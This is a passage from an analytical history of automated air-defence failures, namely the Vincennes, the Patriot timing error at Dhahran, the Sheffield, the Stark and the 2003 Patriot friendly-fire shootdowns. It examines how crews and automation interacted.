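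The display is a weaker explanation for the false reports of a descent. The crew members broadcasting warnings to the aircraft correctly gave its altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and then 10,000 feet, so people on the Vincennes could read the figures under the same conditions. A display that showed the climb directly would have made the mistaken reports harder to believe, but someone still had to misread or confuse the figures, or imagine a descent.

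None of this settles who was legally responsible. Crowe said Iran bore principal responsibility because its gunboats had started the fight and its controllers had let an airliner fly into it. Iran answered that the American ships were in its territorial waters, and asked ICAO's governing council to condemn the United States and recognise the shootdown as an international crime. According to ICAO's *Observations of the International Civil Aviation Organization* (1992), the council instead adopted a resolution attributing the accident to "events and errors in identification of the aircraft".

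### Four reports that may have been one

Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer's data. Rogers received his information through several people, and on the most important points it was less accurate than the computer's data. This complicates the lesson that people should check machines because machines make mistakes.

Aegis measured the aircraft's altitude correctly, but it could not tell an Airbus from an F-14, so people still had to work out what the aircraft was and whether its pilot meant to attack. The accurate altitude data therefore does not show that the computer should have made the decision. An operator had labelled the track an assumed enemy as soon as it left the coast. Crowe argued that even without the F-14 report, this label would have obliged Rogers to treat the aircraft the same way.

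Comparing the summary with the sensor data, as officers did in November 1979, would also have exposed the error on the Vincennes. The faulty summary was a chain of spoken reports, and the sensor data were on the consoles. The check requires someone to look at the data independently, but the air-warfare officer relied on what his colleagues told him.

Agreement among the crew may have made the descent seem better established than it was. Crowe noted that three other people had supported the information coordinator's belief, but that they might not have reached it independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds are 20 to 1 against an aircraft being an attacker, and that a report of a descent is five times as likely for an attacker as for an airliner. Four independent reports would change the odds to

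(1 ÷ 20) × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 ≈ 31

or about 31 to 1 that it was an attacker. If three of the four people were only repeating the first, the odds would still be 4 to 1 against. A captain who hears that the aircraft is descending cannot tell which of these situations he is in unless somebody tells him where the reports came from.

Petrov had also judged his display by what he expected, and five missiles were too few for the attack he had imagined. The crew of the Vincennes expected an Iranian attack that weekend, so an ambiguous aircraft looked to them like a fighter. Human judgement helped in the first case and did harm in the second, partly because Petrov's expectation led him to the right conclusion while the crew's misled them.

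Fogarty wanted missile exercises to include some drones that flew like airliners and used civilian codes, close to the simulated attackers. This training would have changed what crews expected. A crew that had practised only against attackers would have had little experience of deciding not to fire.

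## What happened when automated defences failed to warn or fire?

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. The Patriot battery protecting Dhahran's air base did not fire, because a timing error had left its radar searching for the missile in the wrong place. Anti-ship missiles had earlier got through the defences of two warships, killing 20 people on HMS Sheffield in 1982 and 37 on USS Stark in 1987. The Stark's crew had tracked the attacking aircraft for several minutes before it fired, whereas the crew at Dhahran may have had no information to act on.

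GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) is the fullest account of Dhahran. Its auditors read the relevant parts of the program and checked the Army's explanation against them. Patriot had no built-in recorder, and American commanders had decided against attaching portable ones because they feared these might shut the system down unexpectedly. The auditors could work out what the software would do after 100 hours of running, but they apparently had no recording from that night.

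### How Patriot predicts where a missile will be

Patriot's radar first searches its whole beam. When it detects something with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should be when the radar next looks. It then processes only the echoes from a limited region around that point, called the range gate. If an object appears inside the gate, the system confirms it as a Scud and keeps tracking it. If the gate is in the wrong place, the software discards the missile's echo along with everything else outside the gate.

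The prediction depends on the object's velocity and the time since the radar last detected it. A Scud flies at about 3,750 miles per hour (1,680 metres per second), so an error of a tenth of a second misplaces the gate by about 168 metres.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which a computer can store exactly. To use the count in a prediction, the software had to convert it into seconds by multiplying it by 0.1, and a computer cannot store 0.1 exactly in binary. Binary fractions are sums of halves, quarters, eighths and so on, and no finite sum of these equals one tenth, just as no finite decimal equals one third. In binary, one tenth is

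0.000110011001100110011001100...

with the pattern 0011 repeating for ever. Patriot's computer, a 1970s design, had registers only 24 bits long. It kept the first 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest, so its value for 0.1 was too small by about 0.000000095.

There are 3,600,000 tenths of a second in 100 hours, so the error after that time was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

At 1,680 metres per second, a Scud travels about 575 metres in that time. GAO's table gives the same time error, 0.3433 seconds, but a shift of 687 metres. That implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second, faster than the speed GAO quotes elsewhere in the report. Either way, the gate was off by more than half a kilometre.

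| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the gate (metres) | Shift as a share of the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 120% |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 | 180% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

The first three columns are GAO's. The last is extrapolated from its statement that the gate shifted by 20% in eight hours and that the shift grew in proportion to running time. At a 50% shift, reached after 20 hours, the target is at the edge of the gate and Patriot can no longer track it. The battery had been running for 100 hours by the time of the attack.

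### The repair that stopped the errors cancelling

A few months later, Skeel pointed out a puzzle in this arithmetic in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, not the time since the system started. If both pulse times are wrong by almost the same amount, subtracting one from the other cancels nearly all the error. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error would be about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud moves less than two millimetres.

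Skeel, a computer scientist, inquired further and learned that programmers had modified the 20-year-old software to cope with fast ballistic missiles. They had added a more accurate routine for converting clock time, but had not inserted it in all of the half-dozen or so places where the program needed the conversion. The computer was therefore subtracting a time with the old error from a time without it, so the full 0.34-second error remained.

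GAO does not mention the partial repair that Skeel describes, and he does not name his sources. But unlike GAO, he explains why an error in the absolute time would affect the interval between two pulses. If he is right, the battery would have been safer using the old, less accurate conversion throughout.

The fault also mattered much less in the conditions engineers had designed Patriot for. They expected it to defend Europe against aircraft flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to move after a few hours to avoid detection. After five hours, even the uncancelled error would have shifted the gate by only about 12 metres for such an aircraft. In Saudi Arabia, the Army kept the batteries in fixed positions, ran them for days and used them against targets two and a half times as fast.

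### Two weeks' notice

The Army knew about the fault two weeks before the attack. Israeli commanders had attached recorders to the Patriots they controlled, and on 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama received the recorded data, which showed the 20% shift after eight hours. Officials thought the Israeli experience was unusual because they assumed other users did not run their systems for that long. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February.

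Officials did not use the Israeli figures to work out how long a battery could safely run. The calculation was simple, since a gate that shifts by 20% in eight hours shifts by 50% in 20. On 21 February their office sent users a message warning that "very long run times" could shift the gate and that a software change was on its way, but it did not specify a number of hours. Officials later told GAO that they had presumed nobody would run a battery long enough for it to stop tracking targets, so they had seen no need for more detail.

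The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours when the Scud arrived, so its crew had last restarted it around the day of that message. Restarting took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero. Restarting every eight hours would have taken the battery offline for about 0.3% of the time. The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Officials blamed the delay on difficulty arranging transport in wartime.

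In the Army's first public explanation, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*, investigators said that a computer failure had paralysed the system. This was accurate but incomplete, because by 21 February the Army had enough information to prevent the failure without new software, by telling crews to restart their Patriot batteries at least every few hours.

The clock error explains why the battery did not fire, but the 28 soldiers might have died even if it had. Skeel notes serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

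### What could a supervisor have done?

Patriot could not have intercepted the Scud at Dhahran in either semi-automatic or automatic mode, because both modes need a track and the system could not keep one on the missile. Keeping a person in the loop helps prevent firing at the wrong object, but that person cannot fire at an object the computer has discarded.

GAO does not describe what the crew saw on their screens, but a screen showing no Scuds would have been weak evidence that the battery was working. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that a Scud comes within a battery's view in one hour out of 100. Even a perfect battery would show no Scud in the other 99 hours, so an operator could watch for days without being able to distinguish it from a battery that could not detect Scuds at all.

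Ordinary aircraft might not have exposed the fault either, because the gate shifted in proportion to the target's speed. For an airliner at 250 metres per second, it would have moved only about 86 metres after 100 hours. If the gate was the same size for aircraft as for Scuds, the airliner would still have been inside it, and the battery could have kept tracking slow aircraft normally after it had lost the ability to track Scuds.

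The Israelis discovered the problem by studying recordings rather than by watching screens. They could see the target drifting away from the centre of the gate while Patriot was still able to track it. An indicator of that drift on the operator's console could have warned a crew. A fixed rule about restarting the system could also have prevented the failure, even if nobody at the battery understood the reason for it. In 1979 and 1980, American officers had rejected false warnings by comparing a display with the sensor data behind it. The crew at Dhahran had no reason to make such a comparison because their screen was empty.

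### HMS Sheffield: a masked receiver and an absent officer

Both people and equipment failed on HMS Sheffield. The ship was one of three destroyers screening the British fleet in the Falklands War on 4 May 1982, when an Argentine aircraft attacked it with an Exocet, a sea-skimming missile. Hansard (1986), the record of the British Parliament, contains a defence minister's account of the attack.

According to the minister, the aircraft flew in beneath the destroyers' radar cover, giving them only brief chances to detect it. The Sheffield also had a receiver that could detect an attacker's radar, but the ship's satellite transmitter was interfering with it. The crew was using the transmitter to send an urgent message to another ship in the task group, and nobody had judged the threat serious enough to forbid this. A nearby destroyer, HMS Glasgow, did pick up signs of the attack, but officers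 doubted they were real because there had been spurious radar contacts on previous days. The missile hit only a few minutes after Glasgow's first detection.

The minister did not mention that officers were missing from the Sheffield's operations room. According to the UK Defence Journal, the Navy's board of inquiry found that the officer in charge of air defence had gone to the wardroom for a coffee. The captain, a submariner, and his second-in-command, a helicopter pilot, were also elsewhere, and both lacked experience of air defence in this kind of ship. The board thought that quick and correct reactions might have foiled the attack. Its caution was justified, because an officer at his post would still have had a masked receiver, a radar that initially showed nothing and a warning from another ship that resembled earlier false ones.

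### USS Stark: a tracked aircraft and a gun on standby

The Stark's crew had much better information. On the evening of 17 May 1987, an American radar aircraft identified an Iraqi Mirage fighter heading down the Persian Gulf and passed its track to ships in the area. The Navy's formal investigation, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp and released by the U.S. Navy (2018) with its opinions blacked out, sets out the last minutes:

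- **9.03 p.m.** With the Mirage 43 nautical miles away, a radar operator asked to send it a standard warning. The tactical action officer, who was running the ship's defence in the captain's absence, replied, "No, wait".
- **9.05 p.m.** The Mirage turned towards the ship at 32.5 miles. Nobody in the combat centre noticed.
- **9.07 p.m.** The Mirage fired its first Exocet. A lookout saw a bright light on the horizon, which someone initially identified as a surface contact. The tactical action officer noticed the turn and sent for the captain, who was not in his cabin or on the bridge.
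- **9.08 p.m.** The crew sent two radio warnings and began arming the launchers for chaff, which confuses a missile's radar. The Mirage fired again.
- **9.09 p.m.** The lookout reported an incoming missile, but the report did not reach the tactical action officer. Both missiles hit, 20 to 30 seconds apart.

The automatic tracker for the ship's air-search radar was broken, but an operator tracked the Mirage continuously by hand. It is less clear whether the ship's sensors detected the missiles. The U.S. Naval Institute reports that the warning receiver should have detected them, but that its software might have been out of date. The receiver's operator had also switched off the audible missile alarm because it went off too easily and distracted him from other signals.

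Other equipment was working but not ready. The Stark's radar-guided Phalanx gun could shoot down incoming missiles without an order for each shot when set to automatic. It stayed on standby throughout the attack, and the ship never fired a weapon. The technician who operated the Phalanx had gone to the toilet about 20 minutes earlier, and the weapons control post was vacant until after the first launch. The captain believed the ship was at a higher state of readiness than his officers did.

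Sharp blamed the ship's leadership. The Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack* quotes his conclusion that the combat system, if used properly, could have defended the ship before it was hit. The captain and the tactical action officer resigned without facing courts martial. Sharp was probably too confident about the Phalanx gun. A misconnected wire made the gun fail a test intermittently, and the crew had not fired it for calibration in eight weeks. The missiles also approached near the edge of its blind zone, so the ship might have had to turn before the gun could engage them.

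The crew's calm was based on experience. Iraqi aircraft had flown some 330 such missions in nine months and hit 40 ships, none of them American warships. Iraq was close to being an ally, and American commanders were anxious not to shoot down one of its aircraft. But before the Stark joined the American force in the Gulf, briefers had warned its captain that an indiscriminate attack was a significant danger, though a deliberate one was unlikely. His officers expected the Mirage to fly past and interpreted what they saw accordingly. The crew of the Vincennes made the opposite mistake 14 months later, when they expected an attack.

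The tactical action officer had options between shooting down the Mirage and doing nothing. Three days earlier, an Iraqi Mirage had approached the destroyer USS Coontz. When it was 39 miles away, the crew challenged it by radio, turned the ship to give its weapons a clear line of fire, loaded a missile on the launcher and armed the chaff. The aircraft never turned towards the ship. All these steps were reversible, and none would have harmed a friendly pilot. The Navy's standing orders required this kind of graduated response.

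### Why misses lead to faster and more automatic firing

The Stark's crew had about two minutes between the first launch and the first impact, and they spent much of it looking for the captain, filling an empty seat and sending someone outside to arm the launchers, which alone took 45 seconds. A ship that detects a sea-skimming missile only as it comes over the horizon may have less than a minute. If a person has to notice the missile, report it, get permission and press a switch, time can run out even when nobody makes a mistake. An automatic gun removes most of these delays. The Royal Navy improved its ships' close-in weapons after the loss of the Sheffield, and HMS Glasgow carried two Phalanx guns from 1989.

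Misses also affect how commanders weigh the risk of failing to fire at a real threat against the risk of firing at the wrong target. When a missile gets through and kills people on their own side, investigators ask why nobody fired. Nobody investigates when a crew correctly holds fire, because nothing has happened. Commanders who learn mainly from inquiries will therefore hear more about the dangers of waiting.

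Something like this seems to have happened in the Gulf. Sharp found that the rules of engagement in force in May 1987 already allowed the Stark to defend itself before it was hit, but the Navy still changed them after the attack. In the US Department of Defense's published inquiry into the Vincennes, Admiral Crowe commented that people should judge the shooting down of Flight 655 in its local context, which he said included "the STARK tragedy". This shows that the Navy's most senior officers thought the earlier failure was relevant to the later mistake, but it does not prove that the memory of the Stark made the captain of the Vincennes fire.

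More automatic firing would have addressed only some of these failures. On the Stark, a Phalanx in automatic mode might have saved lives. The gun works only at close range, so leaving it on automatic endangers fewer passing aircraft than leaving a long-range missile battery on automatic. The Sheffield first needed earlier detection, and the British government responded partly by putting radar helicopters on its aircraft carriers. At Dhahran, automatic firing would have made no difference, because the computer had lost the target before there was a decision to make about firing.

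Making the systems more sensitive could even cause more misses. The British officers doubted a real warning because they had seen false contacts before, and the Stark's operator had silenced the alarm that might have alerted him because of earlier false alarms. A lower threshold would have given both crews more false alarms, which could have made them more likely to ignore a real one.

The Army regarded Patriot's performance against the Scuds in 1991 as a success, which gave it less reason to worry about such trade-offs and encouraged it to trust the system's automatic mode when it sent Patriot back to the region in 2003. The Army at first claimed to have intercepted 80% of the Scuds in Saudi Arabia, but later testimony to Congress suggested that the rate may have been below 10%.

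## Why did Patriot batteries shoot down friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003?

Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq because the system's software labelled them as missiles and the Army had trained its crews to trust those labels. On the night of 22 March, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado, killing its crew of two. On 2 April, another battery destroyed a U.S. Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq, killing the pilot. Between these shootdowns, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. American Patriot crews are also known to have fired at nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, and they destroyed all nine.

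The labels mattered because Patriot crews had no orders to shoot at aircraft. According to the Defense Science Board, their job was to stop ballistic missiles, and they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. Captain Ben Martinez, who commanded a battery, said in FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* that if an aircraft's IFF failed in a safe corridor, a crew had to treat it as unknown and could not fire at it. This rule protected only objects that the system had classified as aircraft, based on their speed, height, path and IFF reply. Once the system had labelled a jet as a missile, the crew followed the rules for missiles.

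### A Tornado with a silent transponder

Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Rhys Williams were flying their Tornado back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait at 2.48 a.m. on 23 March (still 22 March in London). They had bombed targets around Baghdad and were 16 miles from the base, according to BBC News' *RAF Iraq deaths were 'avoidable'* (2006). The Tornado was at 17,938 feet and had just started its descent when the missile hit, according to the Ministry of Defence summary of the RAF's inquiry.

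The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply and fired. The RAF board found that the crew had followed the rules of engagement. It also listed eight contributory factors, and changing any one of several of them would probably have saved the aircraft.

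Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were broad enough to fit a descending jet, and one of them was the lack of an IFF reply. The crew's own failure to get a reply was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed, because the computer had already used the lack of a reply to classify the aircraft as a missile.

The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about. Ground staff had tested Mode 4, the encrypted mode, before the engines started, and a British missile unit that regularly checked departing aircraft reported no problem. But the board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any challenge during the mission. The board thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and investigators learned that some power failures produced no cockpit warning.

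Early reports blamed the Tornado's dead crew. *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation for a Texas television station, describes how soldiers at another Patriot battery heard that the crew were at fault, and notes published claims that they had failed to turn on their IFF. The board concluded that the navigator had not switched it off, deliberately or by accident.

The battery could also have tried Mode 1, which all coalition aircraft used over Iraq, but nobody had loaded the codes. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. But the codes would have helped only if the Tornado could still reply in Mode 1, which it could not have done if its whole transponder had lost power.

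The battery was working largely alone. Its communications equipment was still coming from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. It had no data link of its own to show what other units could see. The board suggested that this isolation might also explain the missing Mode 1 codes. With a wider view of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF had failed.

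According to the British board, the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. In his 2007 study for the Army, Hawley gives a figure of less than ten seconds, which would leave a crew little time to watch the track before accepting or rejecting the computer's label. The board's figure is probably the better guide to how long the crew could have waited, because the board was investigating this engagement and had witness statements from both countries, while Hawley mentions his figure in passing, in a discussion of ballistic missiles.

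Waiting would have gone against the crew's training, because the Army taught Patriot crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They practised recognising threats in general, with little attention to which weapons Iraq had or how to spot a false alarm. The board called the crew fully trained, but Andrew Walker, the coroner at the British inquest in 2006, said that their training was inadequate and the deaths were "entirely avoidable". Both descriptions can be correct if the crew had completed an inadequate course. An Army board of inquiry, which Hawley quotes, also criticised the training, calling Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained "to such a limited standard".

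People far from the battery also made mistakes. The Tornado's crew followed the published speeds and heights for returning to base, but the planners who wrote them had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries or the range of their missiles. There was a procedure for aircraft with a failed IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew about the failure.

American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. Nobody faced charges or discipline. The transponder did matter, because a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the classification and the shot.

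But the Army had good reason to expect transponders to fail. The Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had made a serious effort to fix it. According to an Army briefing covered in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, so many systems had challenged the same aircraft in earlier tests that their transponders became overloaded. If, to use an invented figure, 1% of transponders had failed to answer, 410 of the 41,000 coalition flights in the war would have been silent. A battery that treats silence as a sign of a missile needs another way to recognise those aircraft.

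### An American pilot fires on a Patriot

On 24 March, an American F-16 fired an anti-radiation missile at a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. According to Central Command's first account, reported in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, the battery's radar had locked on to the jet. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The crew in Kuwait had thought the same type of missile was attacking them.

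The Defense Science Board says the pilot mistook the Patriot for an enemy missile system. Pilots were already nervous about Patriots. In a history of the air war quoted in The National Interest's *Fact*, Lambeth found that Patriot radars had locked on to more than a few allied aircraft. The aircrews had to manoeuvre hard, drop chaff and call radar aircraft to help get the battery to break its lock.

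It is unclear whether the battery was about to fire at the F-16. The Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing* reported that the battery had locked on in preparation for firing. According to Government Executive, the crew had left the system on automatic while they took cover, and it mistook the F-16 for an enemy. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) says the crew were sheltering from Iraqi mortar fire, but suggests that Patriot's software recognised the F-16's IFF signal.

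If the battery really was on automatic with nobody at the controls, no one there could have stopped a launch. However, neither Central Command's first account nor the Defense Science Board's summary mentions an absent crew. The radar lock is weak evidence that a launch was close, because a radar has to track an aircraft before the system can identify it.

The Tornado and F-16 incidents both happened because American air defences and the aircraft flying over them had no reliable way to identify each other. Central Command called the incidents "separate and distinct", and their immediate causes did differ, since a computer misclassified the Tornado and the F-16's pilot misidentified the Patriot.

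### Missiles that were not there

Before the invasion started, Patriot crews were already seeing missiles that did not exist. Riggs, who was reporting from inside a Patriot battalion in Kuwait, watched this happen. Once, an employee of Raytheon, the Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the command post door and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18.

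Soldiers and commanders told him they had never seen such false tracks before reaching Kuwait. One officer wrote daily reports about them, which he said went to higher command. The battalion's commander demanded an explanation from a Raytheon representative. The company's trainer could not make the system reproduce the false tracks, so crews could not practise recognising them.

A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen similar tracks before the invasion. According to an internal Army report quoted by Riggs, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait, and doing so could have reduced the problem. The U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), an information paper, describes the same failure to share information involving units in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Jordan. It adds that soldiers knew very little about the settings loaded into Patriot at start-up or their effect on the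 air battle.

The Army had also encountered false tracks in the 1991 Gulf War. GulfLINK's *False Alarms and False Targets*, a Pentagon account of the war, explains that the back of the Patriot radar picked up stray signals from radar aircraft, jammers, airport radars and communications equipment, and that flawed software processed them as targets. Patriots fired at some of these false targets. Crews put makeshift shrouds over the backs of the radars, and engineers changed the software, which eventually solved the problem.

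The false tracks of 2003 may have had more than one cause. Hawley attributes the one that preceded the F/A-18 shootdown to electromagnetic interference with the radar, which can produce a track where there is no object. John Pike, a defence analyst, told Riggs that every radar was reporting its own track and that this could have confused the computer. If tracks from different radars are poorly matched, one real aircraft can appear as several.

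At least one battery reportedly fired at a target that did not exist. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes a log from about 12 hours before the Tornado's loss, according to which a battery "auto engaged a spurious track" and the missile left before the crew could override it. If the log is accurate, commanders had evidence that day that a battery in automatic mode could fire at a false target and that its crew might be too slow to stop it.

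### How "ready" came to mean "fire"

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders told batteries to put their launchers on standby. Hawley explains that the commanders apparently wanted a second look at each track before a battery could fire. But they left the batteries in automatic mode, so an order to ready the launchers was still, in effect, an order to fire.

Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two F/A-18s back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a mission. UPI (2003) reported that he had named avoiding Patriot missiles as one of his top concerns in his last e-mail home. His route took him near Karbala, where Patriots were protecting the American division advancing on Baghdad. Intelligence officers had warned one of the Patriot battalions to expect heavy attacks there with chemical warheads.

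The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes the events as summarized by Central Command after its investigation. A Patriot battery identified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which designated the aircraft as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery, nearer the front, detected the aircraft and also identified it as a missile. Its crew decided the missile was heading for them and the troops they were defending. According to the summary, the operators became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile".

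Riggs, citing unnamed sources, reports that the crew's screen that night showed a ballistic missile with a launch point in Iraq and a predicted impact on the battery's own position. The symbol also indicated that several batteries were tracking it. According to his sources, this made it look unlike any of the earlier false tracks. Soldiers who had learned to doubt such tracks may therefore have found this one more convincing.

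The agreement between the batteries was worth much less than it appeared. Two Patriot radars are likely to make some of the same mistakes, because they have similar designs and software and the same interference may reach both. Suppose, with invented figures, that each radar detects nearly every real missile and mistakes one harmless aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, and that 4,000 harmless aircraft fly past for every real missile. If the radars' mistakes were independent, a joint report would almost always be right. If the second radar repeated half of the first one's mistakes, the number of false joint reports for each real missile would be

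4,000 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 2

and a joint report would be right only about one time in three. Like the captain of the Vincennes, the operators had no obvious way to tell whether the reports were independent.

The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, then ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The battery was in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and it launched two PAC-3s, a new type of interceptor that uses its own radar seeker for the final approach and destroys its target by colliding with it. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that White radioed that he had seen the launches, which appeared as two white flashes in his night-vision equipment. He tried to evade the missiles, but they destroyed his aircraft in less than ten seconds.

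Riggs writes that the operators could have pressed a tab on the console to see whether the object was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft. The interceptors launched before anyone pressed it.

A battery about 100 miles further south did make the check that night. On its screen, the other F/A-18 changed from an unknown object to a ballistic missile. Riggs's sources say that officers there had orders to launch but waited to look more closely at the flight data, and so spared the aircraft. They had more time because they were further from the front. If this account is right, the system had the information needed to recognise the mistake, at least for the second aircraft, but the crew near Karbala lacked the time to use it.

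### Did anyone order the launch?

Published accounts of the F/A-18 shootdown differ on how the interceptors came to launch, what the radars had detected, and whether anyone deserved punishment.

| Account | What the radars had detected | How the interceptors launched | Discipline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Command's summary, in press reports | White's aircraft, which two batteries took for a missile | The command centre ordered a battery "to launch status", breaking procedure | None |
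| Hawley | Interference, which produced a false missile track | An order to ready the launchers set off an automatic launch | An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director |
| Riggs's unnamed sources | White's aircraft, which appeared as a ballistic missile | An order to bring the launchers to "operate" began an automated launch | Not known |

The Washington Post reported that the command centre had ordered the launch of two missiles, but the summary, as NBC News quotes it, is less definite. In it, the centre ordered the battery to launch status, and then "two Patriot interceptor missiles were launched". This is consistent with the automatic launch that both Hawley and Riggs describe, so the missiles more likely launched without a separate order to fire.

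The tactical director's intention is harder to establish. Hawley says the director only wanted to prepare for a shot, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. But Central Command's summary says the centre's staff "had to quickly launch a countermissile", which suggests they may have meant to fire all along. In that case, automatic mode would have removed their last chance to reconsider, but it would not have fired against their wishes.

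It is also uncertain whether the computer misclassified White's aircraft or created a missile track from interference. Hawley wrote in 2007 that the system had misclassified the aircraft. Ten years later, in *Patriot Wars*, he wrote that the track was false and that the interceptor, with no missile at the expected location, "found" the F/A-18 with its own seeker. The near miss with the other F/A-18 supports misclassification, because that aircraft's symbol changed from unknown to missile while a crew was watching. But interference would help explain how operators mistook an aircraft for something much faster, which the official summary does not explain, as the Washington Post noted.

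The distinction affects what could have prevented the shootdown. Checking the object's speed should expose a misclassified aircraft, but it might not expose a track made from interference, whose apparent speed could be anything. Better recordings might have shown which of the two occurred, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders was working. The Defense Science Board found that there was often too little data to determine the exact causes of the incidents. A lack of recordings had also hampered investigators at Dhahran 12 years earlier.

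Central Command's spokeswoman said its investigation had found no reason for disciplinary action, even though the summary says the soldiers violated procedures for obtaining launch status. According to Hawley, a later Army board recommended that a general formally reprimand the tactical director for failing to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley does not say whether anyone carried out the recommendation, so both accounts could be correct.

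Hawley thought a reprimand was unwarranted and accused the board of hindsight bias. The timing supports him. If the interceptors took less than ten seconds to reach White, the director had less than ten seconds to discover the mistake and stop them, while his screens and two batteries all identified the target as a missile. The decision to leave the batteries in automatic mode deserves more criticism, because commanders had days to think about it.

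### Learning to trust Patriot

When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode they later relied on. Hawley's early studies supported this advice for use against aircraft. They found that Patriot's software was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations.

In the 1991 Gulf War, crews used Patriot's automatic mode against Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot shot none down. Hawley writes that the Army left the war "very full of itself" about Patriot and became complacent.

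The Army could have drawn a different lesson from the same war. According to GulfLINK, at the start of the air campaign computers decided whether Patriot fired, without any input from soldiers. Patriot units later switched to a manual mode so that operators could decide. The switch was sensible because the system had been firing at false targets, but manual mode did not become the Army's usual way of operating Patriot.

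In 1992, while working on a project for the Army's air defence centre, Hawley tried to persuade the people developing Patriot and its training to be more careful with automatic mode. He failed, so he wrote a paper, *The Human Side of Automation*, that summarised the research on people and automation and applied it to air defence. The Army then did roughly the opposite of what the research suggested, cutting operator training and putting less experienced soldiers in the crews, including in key posts at the batteries and command centres.

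The remaining training emphasised what the Army's board of inquiry called "rote drills". Crews practised standard sequences until they could perform them quickly, and the Army judged their readiness by how well they did so. This prepared them well for ballistic missiles that behaved as expected, but gave them little practice in deciding whether the computer was wrong. According to the Army briefing reported in Government Executive, officers had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skill needed to track all the aircraft around them.

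When operational tests showed Patriot misclassifying tracks, its developers looked mainly for technical solutions and assumed that operators would compensate in the meantime. Hawley found that nobody had tested this assumption. It needed testing because the Army was teaching the same operators to trust the system without question.

The 1992 paper dealt with general problems of supervising automation. After the war, a senior warrant officer on the Army's investigating team told Hawley that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot", which is too generous if taken literally. Hawley himself says that researchers in his field can predict the kinds of mistakes people will make but not when or how often. The story also comes from Hawley, who has a stake in it. But the RAF board and the Defense Science Board independently found that the Army had taught crews to trust Patriot, so the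 main part of his argument does not depend on his account.

Crews' trust in the system was only part of the explanation. Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a watchdog group in Washington, complained that the Army was willing to blame anything except the technology. She had a point, since the radars would have produced false missile tracks however sceptical the crews were. Crews could also quickly learn to distrust Patriot. Riggs's sources say that the day after White's death, the battery that had fired at him saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screen at once. It had lost contact with its command centre and had authority to fire, but its officers held back because they did not trust the system. The sources believed that these tracks were friendly aircraft.

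### Two mistakes in 41,000 flights

Patriot did well at its main task. The Defense Science Board found that crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Other sensors confirmed eight of the interceptions, and the board judged the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. The board called this a "substantial success", and the U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claimed nine interceptions out of nine.

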